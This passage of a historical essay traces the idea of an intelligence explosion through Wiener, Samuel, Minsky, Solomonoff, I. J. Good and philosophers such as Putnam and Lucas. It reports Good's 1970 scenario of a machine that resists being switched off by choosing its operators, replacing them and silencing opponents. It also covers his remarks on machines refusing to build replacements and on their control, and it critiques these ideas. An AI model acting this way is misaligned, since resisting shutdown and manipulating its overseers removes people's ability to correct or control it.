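Ashby argued that the selecting power of such a machine, and "therefore" its intelligence, could exceed its designer's. This is a general argument for superhuman machines but not for an intelligence explosion, because the amplifier he described works on the economy, although somebody could have it design a better amplifier and then give that one the same task. Time's *Intelligence Amplifier* presented his paper to the public as bearing on whether machines will ever be as intelligent as their creators, although Ashby had argued that they could be more intelligent.

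### Wiener's warning and Samuel's reply

In May 1960 Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who named cybernetics, disputed the argument that machines cannot go beyond their makers. He maintained in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (Wiener, 1960) that machines do overcome some of their designers' limitations, and that this makes them both effective and dangerous. According to the paper's subtitle, learning machines may develop unforeseen strategies "at rates that baffle their programmers".

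Wiener worried that people would not understand a machine's actions in time to stop it. He imagined a machine that learns to fight wars by playing war games. If the rules for winning the game differ from what the country wants, the machine may win on points and destroy the country. He compared this to the sorcerer's apprentice, who makes a broom fetch water and almost drowns because he cannot make it stop. He concluded that if we cannot interfere with a machine once it has started, we had better be sure that we gave it the purpose we really want.

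Arthur Samuel, an engineer at IBM, published a refutation in the same journal, *Science*, that September. He had written a program that learned to play draughts better than he did, but he insisted that a machine has no will and that nothing comes out of it that somebody has not put in. Any intentions it seems to have, he argued, are the programmer's or follow from them by rules the programmer gave it. Samuel allowed that a program might change its own rules, or its way of changing them, and that one machine might even design and build a better one, but only after somebody had told it how to proceed. He thought that anyone who believes a machine could develop a will of its own must either believe in magic or think that human will is an illusion too.

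Samuel's reply does not answer Wiener's main point. The apprentice's broom has no will of its own, and it is dangerous because it does exactly what the apprentice told it to do. Even if every intention in the war machine comes from its programmers, they may have stated the wrong one. Samuel had a better case against people who feared that machines would rebel. He did not change his mind about Wiener's 1960 paper. Commenting on another Wiener essay in *The Future of Automatic Machinery*, Samuel (1981) called that essay level-headed and contrasted it with the 1960 paper.

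The blog post *Norbert Wiener's Paper "Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation"* points out that Wiener's warning overlaps strongly with recent discussions of AI risk. The overlap concerns machines with badly chosen goals, and Wiener's argument doesn't require machines that improve machines. It was Samuel who mentioned those, in an article meant to reassure people. He treated them as a further elaboration of programming and didn't discuss what might happen if an improved machine went on to build an even better one.

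### Self-improvement as a research topic

The proposal for the 1956 Dartmouth workshop, which gave artificial intelligence its name, lists self-improvement as one of seven topics. John McCarthy, Marvin Minsky, Nathaniel Rochester and Claude Shannon wrote it in August 1955 to request funding for a summer's work. In three sentences on the topic, they said that a truly intelligent machine would probably do things best described as self-improvement, that people had already proposed some schemes for this, and that it seemed possible to study the question abstractly.

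The Dartmouth proposal did not say how far such improvement might go. It also avoided the question of whether the machine would really think, and defined the problem as making a machine behave in ways we would call intelligent in a person. This is close to Turing's position, but people who wanted to spend a summer writing programs would have had a practical reason to adopt it anyway.

Minsky went much further in *Scientific American* in September 1966. He predicted that once people had written programs with a real capacity for self-improvement, "a rapid evolutionary process will begin". In 1955 he and his colleagues had expected intelligent machines to improve themselves, but he now expected self-improvement to produce the intelligence. As a machine improved itself and its model of itself, he wrote, we would begin to see the phenomena associated with consciousness, intuition and intelligence.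 He thought it unreasonable to suppose that machines could become nearly as intelligent as us and then stop, or that we would always be able to compete with them.

Minsky's prediction has three features that von Neumann's lacks: the process is fast, it concerns intelligence, and the machines do the improving. But he gives little argument for the speed. A program might make itself a little better and then run out of improvements it can find, as later learning programs often did. His prediction also came a year after Good's 1965 paper, so it cannot show that the idea grew out of AI research independently.

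### Solomonoff's equations

Ray Solomonoff, who had attended the Dartmouth workshop, tried to work out how fast the process would be. His 1985 paper "The Time Scale of Artificial Intelligence" considers what happens when machines can do the work of computer scientists. Let C be the size of the research community, with each machine counted as the number of people it could replace, and let x be the amount of machine research that a dollar buys. The model then has two equations:

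d(ln x)/dt = AC

dC/dt = Rx

In the first, the proportional rate of progress depends on the number of researchers, and A is the contribution of each one. In the second, a community spends a fixed sum, R, on new machine researchers every year. If all the researchers are human and their number is constant, x doubles at regular intervals, much as computing power per dollar had done for decades. But once x adds to C, better machines increase the number of researchers, who then make better machines sooner.

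Dividing one equation by the other gives dx/dC = AC/R, so x equals AC²/2R plus a constant. Putting this into the second equation gives

dC/dt = AC²/2 + constant

For large C this is Ord's equation with an exponent of 2, so C passes every finite level before a finite date, which Solomonoff called the infinity point. In a simple case, the researchers take four years to double their speed, then two years, then one, then six months, and so on, so all the doublings together take eight years. Like Ord, Solomonoff did not expect anything to become infinite.

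The explosion depends mostly on the first equation, which assumes that discoveries never become harder to make. If each doubling instead took twice as much research as the one before, the researchers would work twice as fast each time but have twice as much to do, so every doubling would take four years and there would be no explosion. The model also leaves out delays that do not depend on thinking. If each doubling needs a new chip factory, and building one takes at least a year, speed can't double more than once a year however clever the researchers are.

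Solomonoff did not have to decide whether his machines think. His variable C measures how much research gets done, and his equations would be the same if the researchers had no inner life. He showed what has to be true for an explosion to happen, but he did not originate the idea, since Good's paper had already been in print for twenty years.

### What von Neumann owed to Turing

The main writers discussed here knew the debate on machine thought, and most took part in it. In a 1952 paper in a philosophy of science journal, Ashby asked whether a mechanical chess player can outplay its designer. Wiener and Samuel argued about a version of Lovelace's objection.

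Von Neumann contributed to the debate in the lecture that introduced his self-reproducing machine. He said that people often claim no mechanism could do everything the human nervous system does, and try to name something it could not do. In 1943 McCulloch and the logician Walter Pitts had studied networks of idealised nerve cells that either fire or don't. According to von Neumann, their result means that a finite network of such cells can do anything that can be described completely and unambiguously in words. So if someone describes precisely enough a task that machines supposedly cannot do, a machine can do it. But he added that a full description of what makes two shapes look alike might take more volumes than anyone could write, and that the simplest description of our visual judgment might be the wiring of the brain itself.

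The self-reproducing machine doesn't depend on any of this, including von Neumann's reply to the sceptics in the lecture. The constructor follows a description and the copier duplicates it, and neither has to think or imitate anybody who does.

Von Neumann's self-reproducing machine did depend on mathematics from Turing, specifically the universal machine in Turing's 1936 paper. Without the idea that one machine can read and carry out the description of any machine, von Neumann would have had no constructor. He explained Turing's machine at length before presenting his own, and called his principle closely related to Turing's. At Illinois he spoke of coming close to "Turing's trick". He changed only the output. Turing's machine writes symbols on a tape, whereas von Neumann needed a machine whose output is made of the same parts as the machine itself.

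In his 1936 paper, Turing asked which problems in mathematics a fixed procedure can solve. He arrived at his machine by analysing what a person does when calculating with pencil and paper, and he referred to the person's "state of mind", which a defender of the strong claim could cite as evidence that the paper was already about thought. McCulloch also said in the discussion at Pasadena that the paper had helped him and Pitts to treat the brain as a Turing machine. But Turing did not claim that his machine thinks, and von Neumann used only the result about descriptions. Shannon (1958), in *Von Neumann's Contributions to Automata Theory*, placed the new subject next to logic and the theory of Turing machines, the use of large computers, and the study of the nervous system, but did not list the philosophy of mind.

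Von Neumann's other main source was biology. He took his initial contradiction from living things, and evolution was his reason for believing that complexity can increase.

This line of work could probably have led to the idea of an intelligence explosion without the debate on machine thought. Von Neumann described machines that, above a critical size, can build more capable machines. McCulloch added learning, and Ashby explained how a machine can find what its designer could not. But none of them is known to have combined these ideas before Good did in 1959. They lacked the observation that designing machines is itself intellectual work, so a machine that is better than us at intellectual work should also be better at designing machines. An engineer could have noticed this, and Samuel almost did, but it would come more easily to someone used to arguing about which kinds of intellectual work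 a machine can do.

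## I. J. Good and the intelligence explosion, 1951 to 1982

I. J. Good had been arguing about what machines can do since the war. He was a Cambridge mathematician and strong chess player who joined the codebreakers at Bletchley Park and was Turing's chief statistician for much of the war. The documentary film-maker James Barrat reports in *Why a superintelligent machine may be the last thing we ever invent* that Good and Turing played chess and Go and talked about computers, intelligent machines and an automatic chess player. Max Newman later recruited both men to Manchester.

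People usually quote Good's argument for an intelligence explosion from his 1965 paper, but he had published versions of it in 1959 and 1962. In 1965 he also referred readers to a book review he had written in 1951. The review contains only part of the argument, so it is useful for tracing where the idea started.

### A machine that does its own programming

Good reviewed Hartree's *Calculating Instruments and Machines* in *Reviews of Statistical and Economic Books* (1951), a section of the Royal Statistical Society's journal. Most of the review covers technical matters, such as whether computers should use decimal or binary numbers. Near the end, he took up Hartree's question of whether future machines will "think for themselves", which he explained as handling symbols in an unpredictable but useful way. Good thought Hartree had overlooked that if future machines could do this, machines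 designed before 1948 presumably could too, though perhaps inconveniently. He thought somebody only had to find a suitable program, and noted that Turing and others had given the question some attention.

This is Turing's point about universal machines. Good added that the program would need a source of randomness, which the programmer could supply by putting random numbers in the machine's memory.

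Good then went further than Hartree. He wrote that a machine so nearly human, "or perhaps superhuman", could become a modern oracle. He thought it would probably reach the threshold between being inferior and superior to humans if it "could do its own programming". He added only that such speculations would not suit the matter-of-fact style of Hartree's book.

He did not explain why programming should be the threshold. He may have reasoned that on a general-purpose computer every new ability is a new program, so a machine that writes its own programs no longer depends on people for its abilities. But the phrase could mean something more modest. Within a few years compilers were doing part of a programmer's job by turning formulas into machine instructions, and none became an oracle. Good also didn't say that the machine would write better and better programs, so the review describes a superhuman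 machine and a self-programming machine but not an intelligence explosion.

Still, this is the best documentary evidence that the idea came from the debate on machine thought. Good arrived at the idea of a superhuman machine while commenting on whether machines can think for themselves, and he named Turing in the same passage.

The review also mentions another question from that debate, whether a computer makes a "judgment" when it chooses between instructions. Hartree was unhappy with the word, but Good could not see a clear difference between a judgment and a "conditional selection". Good returned to the question in January 1958, in a talk to a philosophy of science group on whether a machine could make probability judgments. He later summarised the talk in *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence* (Good, 1962), writing that we tend to credit a machine with a judgment when its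 designers and programmers do not fully understand the logic of its decision. So he was discussing with philosophers when to apply a mental word to a machine, eleven months before he first described the intelligence explosion.

### The IBM lecture

Good described it in a lecture at IBM's research laboratory in Yorktown Heights, New York, on 17 December 1958. IBM issued the text the following June as *Speculations on Perceptrons and Other Automata* (Good, 1959). His main subject was the perceptron, a learning machine proposed by the psychologist Frank Rosenblatt.

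A perceptron has a grid of sensory points, each on or off, that serves as a crude retina. Random connections lead from the grid to a layer of association units, and from there to the responses. The simplest version has two responses, such as one for squares and one for circles. When the machine responds correctly, the experimenter strengthens the association units that contributed. After enough examples, the machine should classify the shapes correctly without being given a definition of them. Good thought this was worth trying but was not impressed with the results so far. Rosenblatt seemed to have withdrawn all his theorems, and the first contribution Good credited to him was giving the idea a good name, which had brought it publicity and a grant of $100,000.

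In the lecture, Good also defined learning in a way that bears on self-improvement. An organisation learns if it uses experience to improve its procedure for pursuing an aim. Its way of changing that procedure is itself a procedure, which Good called type II, and it may learn to improve that as well, and so on. A draughts program, for instance, might learn how much a king is worth, and then learn how quickly to revise such values after a defeat. This is recursive self-improvement within one machine, much like the snowball effect that Turing hoped for in 1952. But Good used the idea for a conjecture about the layers of the cerebral cortex, and did not connect it with the intelligence explosion.

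On the last page, Good imagined that somebody had designed a "good enough" machine, at a cost of perhaps $100 million, and put it to work designing a better one. At this point, he wrote, "an 'explosion' will clearly occur". Machines would take over all the problems of science and technology, and people would no longer have to work. Whether this led to Utopia or to human extermination would depend on how the machines handled the problem, so the important thing would be to give them the aim of serving human beings.

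Good also thought that no mechanical brain would be really useful until it was near "the critical size". If so, there would be only a very short time between having no very good machines and having a great many exceedingly good ones. He concluded that people should work on simulating intelligence with ordinary computers, because this would lengthen the transition and give everyone a chance to adapt. This advice is questionable because the same work might also bring the critical size closer. Muehlhauser's timeline leaves the advice out, ending its quotation from the lecture just before this passage.

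Good guessed that a really useful artificial brain was twenty years away, multiplied or divided by one and a half, which means it would arrive between 1972 and 1988.

In Barrat's account, IBM asked Good in 1960 to evaluate the perceptron, and the idea of an intelligence explosion originated in talks Good gave two years later. Barrat links the idea to the Cuban missile crisis and the assassination of President Kennedy. These events may have affected how Good wrote about human survival in the 1960s, but they cannot explain an idea he had presented at IBM in 1958.

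### From a lizard to Newton

Good's 1962 essay begins with Turing. It appeared in *The Scientist Speculates*, a collection of half-worked-out ideas that Good edited with two colleagues. Turing's 1950 paper, Good wrote, had disposed of many philosophical objections and had probably encouraged people to write learning programs. He then discussed the cliché that a computer does only what its programmers tell it to do, "except when it goes wrong". He thought the cliché had begun to wear thin, because computers now played draughts and proved theorems, and some of their proofs were better than the ones their programmers would have thought of. His example was a proof that the base angles of an isosceles triangle are equal. Call the triangle AOB, with OA equal to OB. Then AOB and its mirror image BOA are congruent, so the angles must match. (Pappus of Alexandria had found the same proof some sixteen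 centuries earlier.)

Good then described a route to the explosion. A human baby is the product of billions of years of evolution, but its ancestors were human for only about the last million. Good inferred that the main problem was to build a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard. Engineers could then probably build one with the latent intelligence of a baby at many times the expense, and "the baby Newton and better" for a small percentage more. People would educate this machine, teach it how it was made, and ask it to design a larger and far more economical one. Science would then develop explosively, by which he meant far faster than it ever had before.

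This argument measures difficulty by how long evolution took, but the length of a blind search doesn't show how hard the result will be for an engineer to build. The argument also assumes that machines acquire abilities in the same order as animals did, and Good's own examples contradict this. He noted that a lizard cannot play draughts, but in 1962 a computer could play draughts well and nobody had built a machine with a lizard's abilities. By 1965 he had moved the hardest part to a later stage, and expected most of the struggle to be in building a machine with the intelligence of an ape.

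Good also considered what might stop the explosion. In a note he wondered whether a brain with too many neurons might become "mentally unbalanced", as a business can become too large to run. But he found it more plausible that people are not cleverer because a larger head would make them top-heavy and smaller neurons might let in too much noise. A machine need not have either problem, so he thought it more likely than not that machine intelligence had no ceiling. Even if there was one, he wrote, machines would be "fantastically useful" for finding information. He had evidently given up his 1959 opinion that no mechanical brain would be really useful below the critical size.

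In a note printed after the essay, the editor raises a different limit: some problems might be so hard that even a very good artificial intelligence would take a long time to make progress on them. The editor's example, psychical research, is a poor one, but the point applies equally to designing better machines.

Good then considered the objection that a machine without pleasure or pain cannot have motives. He replied that a homing missile behaves as if it had motives, and that perhaps machines could feel after all. Only the first reply matters for the explosion, because a machine that pursues the design of better machines will produce them whether or not it feels anything. A selfish machine might refuse to design its own replacement, but Good thought people could let it improve itself instead, for example by growing larger. He wanted there eventually to be only one such machine, controlled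 by the United Nations. If America and Russia each built one first, he expected the two machines to meet at a summit conference and join together. He guessed that all this would happen in 1978.

### The argument of 1965

The name "intelligence explosion" comes from *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1965), which grew out of talks in October 1962 and January 1963. History of Information dates the concept to this paper, but Good himself cited the 1951 review, the IBM lecture and the 1962 essay when he mentioned the explosion. What he added in 1965 was a definition that turned the idea into a deduction:

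1. An ultraintelligent machine can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever".
2. Designing machines is one of these activities.
3. So an ultraintelligent machine could design even better machines.
4. So there would "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion, which would leave human intelligence far behind.
5. So the first ultraintelligent machine is the last invention people ever need to make, provided it is docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control.

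In the IBM lecture, Good required only that the machine be "good enough", without saying at what. Under his new definition, anyone who accepts that such a machine exists must also accept that it is better than us at designing machines.

The argument needs several other premises, though, because the definition implies only that the machine designs better than any person. To conclude that it can design something better than itself, we have to add that people designed it and that it was about the best they could do. But Good compares the machine with one person at a time, and a large team working for years would probably have built it. The machine could be far better than every member of the team without being better than the team as a whole. Good had a possible reply in his 1962 essay, where he pointed out that machines could exchange ideas much faster than a human committee, so a group of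 machines might do what one could not.

An explosion also requires the process to repeat, with gains that don't shrink too quickly and rounds that don't take too long. Good gave no reason to expect the gains to stay large enough. He expected electronic parts to work about a million times as fast as neurons, which may be why he took it for granted that each round would be quick. But fast thinking does not by itself shorten the time needed to build and test a new machine.

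Good discussed whether the machine would be willing to design a better one. He recalled a science-fiction story in which a machine refused because it did not want to lose its job. He again answered that the machine could improve itself, gradually acquiring new equipment until nobody would recognise it.

The proviso about docility is circular as it stands. We would need the machine's advice on how to control it, but we could rely on that advice only if we already had some control over the machine or good reason to trust it.

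### Double the cost

Steps 1 to 5 start from an ultraintelligent machine and do not show that anyone can build one. Good argues from ordinary machine intelligence to ultraintelligence a little later, in a reply to the computer expert B. V. Bowden. Bowden had said on British television in August 1962 that there was no point in building a machine as intelligent as a man, since it is easier to make human brains in the usual way. Good agreed that a machine of ordinary intellect would be uneconomical. But he thought it "fairly probable" that if people could build one, they could build an ultraintelligent one "at double the cost".

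The paper gives no direct support for the factor of two. Its closest approach to a reason is the earlier claim that a small percentage turns a baby into a Newton. Human genius suggests that no great increase in materials is necessary, since Newton had an ordinary human skull. But the difference must then lie in how the brain is organised, and nobody knew what it would cost to organise a machine that way. Good himself mentioned an estimate that a whale has about three times as many neurons as a person, and joked that perhaps some whales are ultraintelligent, as some should be if doubling the number of parts were enough.

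Good's argument would hold even if ultraintelligence cost a hundred times as much as ordinary machine intelligence, because a government might still pay for it. This cost ratio matters more for the timing. If it is low, the explosion would follow soon after the first machine of human ability, which people might otherwise regard as no threat.

Good also tried to estimate the machine's value. An economist had valued John Maynard Keynes at no less than £100,000 million to the world, and Good suggested that an ultraintelligent machine might be worth a million times as much, or one "megakeynes". He doubted that anyone would spend more than £100 million, a thousandth of a Keynes, to build it. On these figures the cost is only a thousand-millionth of the machine's value, so a minute chance of success would justify it. But he admitted that the sign of the value was uncertain, because the human race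 might become redundant. If the machine is equally likely to be worth plus or minus a megakeynes, the calculation gives no reason to build it.

Good nevertheless opened the paper with the sentence "The survival of man depends on the early construction of an ultraintelligent machine". He also thought it more likely than not that somebody would build one before the end of the twentieth century.

### Hebb, memory and meaning

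All this takes up only a few of the paper's 52 pages before the references. Thirty-one pages are about memory, information retrieval and groups of neurons, because Good believed that people would have to understand the brain or human thought better before they could design an ultraintelligent machine. He expected the first one to consist largely of an artificial neural network, with very many parts working at once.

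His theory of the brain was a version of one the psychologist Donald Hebb had published in 1949. Hebb proposed that a word or an idea corresponds to an assembly, a large group of neurons that stays active for about half a second and suppresses activity in the rest of the cortex. Good added subassemblies, smaller groups that remain active for some seconds after the assembly has broken up. They carry traces of recent thoughts, which help determine what comes next.

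He illustrated this with the mathematician A. C. Aitken, who could recite hundreds of digits of pi. If there is one assembly for each digit from 0 to 9, the assembly for the digit just recited is not enough to determine the next one, since 6, for example, is followed by different digits in different places. The subassemblies left over from the last six digits are enough, provided that no run of six digits occurs twice in the part Aitken memorised. For example, 4, 1, 5, 9, 2, 6 would then always lead to 5.

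Good treated recall as a problem in statistics. He compared the clues that bring back a memory to the index terms a reader gives a librarian. For a document D and index terms W₁ to Wₘ, Good wrote

log P(D | W₁ … Wₘ) = log P(D) + I(D : W₁ … Wₘ)

where I is the amount of information that the terms provide about D. If one reader in a thousand wants a certain document, and the terms make it a hundred times more likely, then with logarithms to base 10 the sum is −3 + 2 = −1, which is a chance of one in ten. The difficulty is that most combinations of clues have never occurred before, so nobody can find their probabilities by counting. Good had worked on this kind of problem for years. A paper of 1953 in his list of references deals with estimating how common species are from a sample that has missed some of them, and he credited its central idea to Turing. So Turing influenced this part of Good's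 work too, but as a statistician.

Good thought meaning was important mainly because it saves storage. If every proposition can be expressed in a hundred ways, a brain that stored links between sentences would need 10,000 links (100 × 100) to connect two propositions, while a brain that stored meanings would need only one. Good suggested measuring a statement's meaning by comparing how likely each possible next thought is after hearing the statement with how likely it is after hearing its denial.

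Here Good did use the work of philosophers. He took from John Wisdom the observation that we call something a cow if it has enough of a cow's properties, though perhaps none is essential, and restated it in terms of probabilities. He also cited G. E. Moore, Max Black and Rudolf Carnap. But these philosophers were writing about language and probability, not about whether machines can think, and his argument for the intelligence explosion does not depend on their work. Good even expected the network to learn most of semantics by itself, through reward and punishment, as a child does.

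### What Good owed to the debate on machine thought

Good clearly had contact with philosophical thinking about machine thought. Besides his friendship with Turing and the 1958 talk, he wrote a 1962 paper on the mind–body problem whose title includes the question of whether an android could feel pain. In 1965 he asked whether a machine could suffer and whether people should dismantle an ultraintelligent machine once it was obsolete. He cited his 1962 paper and an essay on robots by the philosopher Michael Scriven on these questions, and also quoted the 1962 paper for a point about neurons. He remembered Newman telling him in 1946 that a mathematician might use a computer as "rough paper".

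Neither the 1965 list of references nor the IBM lecture includes Turing. This proves little, because Good cited the 1962 essay, which begins with Turing's paper.

It is less clear whether the argument depended on philosophical thinking about machine thought. Steps 1 to 5 don't need the questions about pain and consciousness. They do need the decision to judge machines by what they do, which Turing had defended in 1950. But Good's 1951 formula, handling symbols in an unpredictable but useful way, doesn't mention imitating people, and Ashby adopted a similar attitude for practical reasons. A statistician could well have judged machines by what they do without Turing.

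Step 3 of the argument fails without an answer to the objection that computers do only what people tell them to do. Good credited Turing with disposing of such objections, but in 1962 he answered this one mostly by pointing to programs that played draughts and proved theorems. So by then he could have answered it without any philosophy.

The remaining step is the observation that designing machines is intellectual work. The earliest trace of it in Good's writings is his 1951 remark about programming, which he made while discussing machine thought. He did not claim the idea as his own. In 1965 he pointed to a science fiction story that assumes machines can design better ones, but he did not name the story or its author, or say when he had read it. If he read such stories before 1951, as a British reader of American magazines could have done, he may have taken the idea from fiction, and Hartree's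 book may only have given him an occasion to state it.

Barrat adds another influence, citing a 1996 interview in which Good said that neural networks had prompted him to write the 1965 paper. This fits the paper's content, which is mostly about neural networks. But this influence does not explain the 1951 review, since Rosenblatt's perceptron came six years later.

The documents therefore support the weak claim well. Good was deeply involved in the debate, and he first wrote about a superhuman machine while commenting on it. The strong claim requires showing that he couldn't have got the idea from science fiction, and his own remarks make that doubtful.

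The opening of the IBM lecture suggests a different debt to philosophy. Good said there that for over two thousand years people had devised tools to aid or partly replace thought, and that most of them were philosophers. He was thinking of Aristotle's logic, the theory of probability and the calculating machines of Pascal and Leibniz.

### Three uses of "critical size"

Von Neumann, Turing and Good all used the image of a critical size within ten years of one another, so Good may have taken it from one of the others.

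| Author | What has to reach the critical size | What grows above it |
|---|---|---|
| Von Neumann, 1949 | A machine, measured by its number of parts | The complexity of the machines it builds |
| Turing, 1950 | A mind, compared to an atomic pile | The number of ideas in that mind |
| Good, 1959 | A mechanical brain, though he gave no measure | The number and quality of machines |

Good's version is closer in substance to von Neumann's, because in both, machines produce better machines. But von Neumann's Illinois lectures, which contain the phrase, were not published until 1966, and he did not use it for the threshold in his published 1948 lecture. Good could have heard it from someone who attended the Illinois lectures. In the IBM lecture, Good cited von Neumann only on how to get reliable results from unreliable components.

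Turing is the more likely source, since Good certainly knew the 1950 paper by 1962 and had probably read it long before. But Good never mentioned the atomic pile when he wrote about the intelligence explosion, and after 1945 any scientist could have connected "critical size" with "explosion".

Good also knew the mathematics of such thresholds from his own work. By 1949 he had published on cascades, in which each member of a generation produces a random number of successors. The theory also applies to plastics, where small molecules link up at random. Above a threshold like the one in an atomic pile, a molecule can grow practically without limit and form a gel. Good published on gels in 1963 and compared them with Hebb's assemblies in 1965. So although he may have borrowed the image from Turing, nobody can show that he did.

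### Switching the machine off

In 1965 Good had relied on the machine itself to advise people on how to control it. Five years later, in *Some future social repercussions of computers*, he called for an association to deal with the dangers (Good, 1970). In the passage quoted in Muehlhauser's timeline, Good argued that even a small chance of an ultraintelligent machine arriving soon justified such an association, because the consequences would be enormous. He hoped for a thorough discussion of the safeguards by 1980.

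Good also replied to people who thought we could always turn off the power, as Turing had suggested in his 1951 radio talk. Good wrote that the machine could recommend its own operators, choosing older men who were not worried about losing their jobs, and suggest paying them well. Then it could replace them with robots. It could have its opponents ridiculed as "Ludditeniks" and later, if necessary, imprisoned or executed. He concluded that people must watch the motivation of machines as carefully as that of politicians.

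In this story, people lose control by following one piece of good advice after another, much as Butler's Victorians kept adopting better engines, and force plays a part only at the end. Good assumed that the machine would try to stay switched on, but did not explain why in this passage. A machine with almost any task has some reason to, since it cannot finish the task once it is off.

The question of machine consciousness also becomes more important in 1970. Good wrote that if machines replaced us, their society might continue in a complex and interesting way, but if they could not be conscious it would be a "zombie world", with nobody there to be interested. He gave such a world a utility of zero, which he ranked above many human societies where most people had lived in misery while a few lived in luxury. So whether machines can be conscious does not affect whether the explosion happens,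 but it greatly affects how bad it would be if they replaced us. However, his comparison is too favourable to the zombie world, because people would lose the future they might otherwise have had, which need not be like the worst societies of the past.

In 1982 Good considered how to design an ethical machine. He observed that philosophers were nowhere near solving their problems after 2,500 years, and Muehlhauser's timeline quotes his suggestion that one could first build an ultraintelligent machine "and then ask it to solve philosophical problems". This has the same difficulty as his 1965 proviso. If we need the right ethics before we can trust the machine, we would be asking a machine we can't yet trust what the right ethics is. The suggestion works better for problems whose solutions people can check, and moral philosophers have seldom agreed on how to check theirs.

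Good became more pessimistic in old age. Barrat obtained a biographical note that Good wrote in 1998, at 82, for a computer society award. Referring to himself in the third person, Good wrote that he now suspected "survival" should be replaced by "extinction" in the first sentence of the 1965 paper. He thought international competition would make it impossible to prevent the machines from taking over, and he called people lemmings. Barrat presents this as a late change of heart, which is true of the 1965 sentence, but Good had already mentioned the extermination of the human race in 1958, in the paragraph where he first described the explosion.

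## Academic philosophy of mind after Turing

Most of the people who argued with Turing in Manchester and on the BBC were scientists who mainly worked on other things. From the late 1950s, professional philosophers took over much of the argument about machine minds. If that argument leads naturally to the idea of superintelligence, some of these philosophers should have arrived at it.

### Scriven's super-computer

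In May 1959 New York University held a symposium on minds and machines, and the philosopher Sidney Hook published the proceedings as *Dimensions of Mind* (Hook, 1960). In his paper "The Compleat Robot", the philosopher Michael Scriven asked which human abilities a machine could have. According to a 1961 review by the philosopher Frederick Schick, *The Thinking Machines*, Scriven claimed that a super-computer would eventually do better at whatever people can do, and suggested how to design such machines.

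Scriven also asked how we could find out whether a robot is conscious. He proposed building a robot that cannot lie, teaching it our language and asking it. This would not settle the matter, because the robot would have learnt the word "conscious" from people whose experiences it might not share, and so could misapply the word without lying.

Scriven's super-computer is a superintelligence as defined here, and he reached the idea by asking what a machine mind could do, which fits the claim that such ideas came from philosophy. But Schick doesn't report him as saying that machines would design better machines. Good did not get the idea of the intelligence explosion from Scriven, because he had described it at IBM five months before the symposium. He may have taken something from Scriven later, since his 1965 paper cites an essay by Scriven on robots, presumably this one, and defines the ultraintelligent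 machine in similar terms. But Good cited the essay on the question of whether machines can suffer, and he had been writing about superhuman machines since 1951.

Norbert Wiener also contributed to the symposium. According to Schick's review, Wiener warned that intelligence and subservience do not go together, and observed that some machines could already rewrite part of their own programs based on past success and failure. Schick contrasts a threat to man's dignity with a threat to his sovereignty, so readers of philosophy could find the idea of a machine takeover in the review in 1961. But the idea came from a mathematician who was already warning about learning machines elsewhere.

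### Putnam's robots

Schick thought the most provocative paper on whether machines think was by the American philosopher Hilary Putnam, reprinted as *Minds and machines* (Putnam, 1975). Putnam argued that the puzzles of the mind–body problem would arise for any computing system that can answer questions about its own structure. For example, it is odd to ask how I know that I am in pain, but not how I know that Smith is. It is equally odd to ask how a Turing machine finds out that it is in state A, since it does not have to examine itself before acting on that state. Putnam concluded that the puzzles have nothing to do with anything unique to human experience.

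Other philosophers helped turn this comparison into functionalism, the view that a state is a pain or a belief because of its role in the whole system, whatever the system is made of. Richard Rorty's *Functionalism, machines, and incorrigibility* (2014), a reprint of an older paper, describes how philosophers adopted this view as an alternative to dualism, behaviourism and materialism. If functionalism is true, a mind like ours could run on parts much faster than neurons, so a functionalist could easily have asked what such a mind would achieve.

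Putnam had an opportunity to ask this in a second paper, *Robots: Machines or Artificially Created Life?* (Putnam, 1964). He imagines a community of robots that speak English and do science but don't know how they are built. A robot says that something looks red whenever a switch inside it, flip-flop 72, is on. When the robots discover the switch, their philosophers argue about whether seeing red is the same thing as having flip-flop 72 on. Putnam remarks that robots can be as bad at philosophy as people, but he sees no reason why a robot couldn't do considerably better than many students.

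Putnam then considers Oscar, a robot that obeys the same psychological laws as human beings, and asks whether Oscar is conscious. One argument against Oscar's consciousness is that a robot only plays back behaviour, as a gramophone plays back music, so if Oscar makes a joke, the wit is his programmer's. Putnam answers that Oscar can learn, and that the programmer invented a system that could one day produce new jokes, not the joke itself. Turing had made much the same reply to Lovelace.

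In Putnam's story, the robots manufacture ROBOTS, whom they regard as mere machines, and a robot philosopher wonders whether ROBOTS have sensations. Putnam thought that once the philosopher knows how a ROBOT is built and what its psychology is, he has nothing further to find out. The philosopher has to decide whether to treat ROBOTS as fellow members of his linguistic community. Putnam thought we are in the same position with robots, so whether they are conscious "calls for a decision and not for a discovery". He preferred to count them as conscious, because discriminating against hard bodies seemed to him as silly as discriminating by skin colour.

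This paper describes machines that do science, learn and make other machines, and it mentions the "ever-accelerating" pace of technical change. But Putnam does not suggest that ROBOTS might be cleverer than the robots who made them, or robots cleverer than us. He mentions "superhuman powers" only in the opening paragraph, where he remembers the science fiction that he and his colleagues read as children. He uses "superintelligent" once, for imaginary beings who might turn out to have created us.

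Putnam says he was interested in robots because he wanted to know "how we should speak about humans", and robots were a borderline case that might clarify the central case of humans. He needed a robot as much like a person as possible, and one cleverer than a person would only have complicated the comparison.

### A truth that the machine cannot prove

The Oxford philosopher J. R. Lucas wanted to show that minds are not machines. In a retrospect on the argument (Lucas, 2003), he says that he wrote his original paper in the wake of Turing's 1950 paper. *Minds, Machines and Gödel* (Lucas, 1961) revives the argument that Polanyi had used in Manchester and works it out in detail:

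1. A machine has a definite number of types of operation and of initial assumptions. We can write these down as rules and axioms, so whatever the machine can produce as true is a theorem of some formal system.
2. Suppose the system is consistent and can do simple arithmetic. Gödel showed how to construct a formula, G, which in effect says "This formula is unprovable in the system".
3. If the system could prove G, then G would be false, and the system would have proved a falsehood. A consistent system cannot do this (the full proof is more careful here), so it cannot prove G.
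4. G says that it is unprovable, so G is true.
5. We can follow this reasoning and see that G is true, but the machine cannot produce G as true.
6. So no machine can do everything that a mind can do.

Newman had replied to Polanyi that a machine could produce such formulas by rule. Lucas considers the same objection and answers that a machine with this rule is still a definite machine, so there is a formula it cannot prove. He concludes that the mind "always has the last word".

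Step 5 is the weakest, because the reasoning shows only that if the system is consistent, G is true. Putnam had pointed out in 1960 that a machine can prove this conditional statement too. To conclude that G is true, we have to know that the machine is consistent, which would be hard to establish for a program of many millions of instructions. Lucas saw this difficulty and answered that a mind may reasonably assert its own consistency on informal grounds, since we reject our contradictions when we notice them. But people have been confident about systems that turned out to be inconsistent, as Lucas himself says of early set theory.

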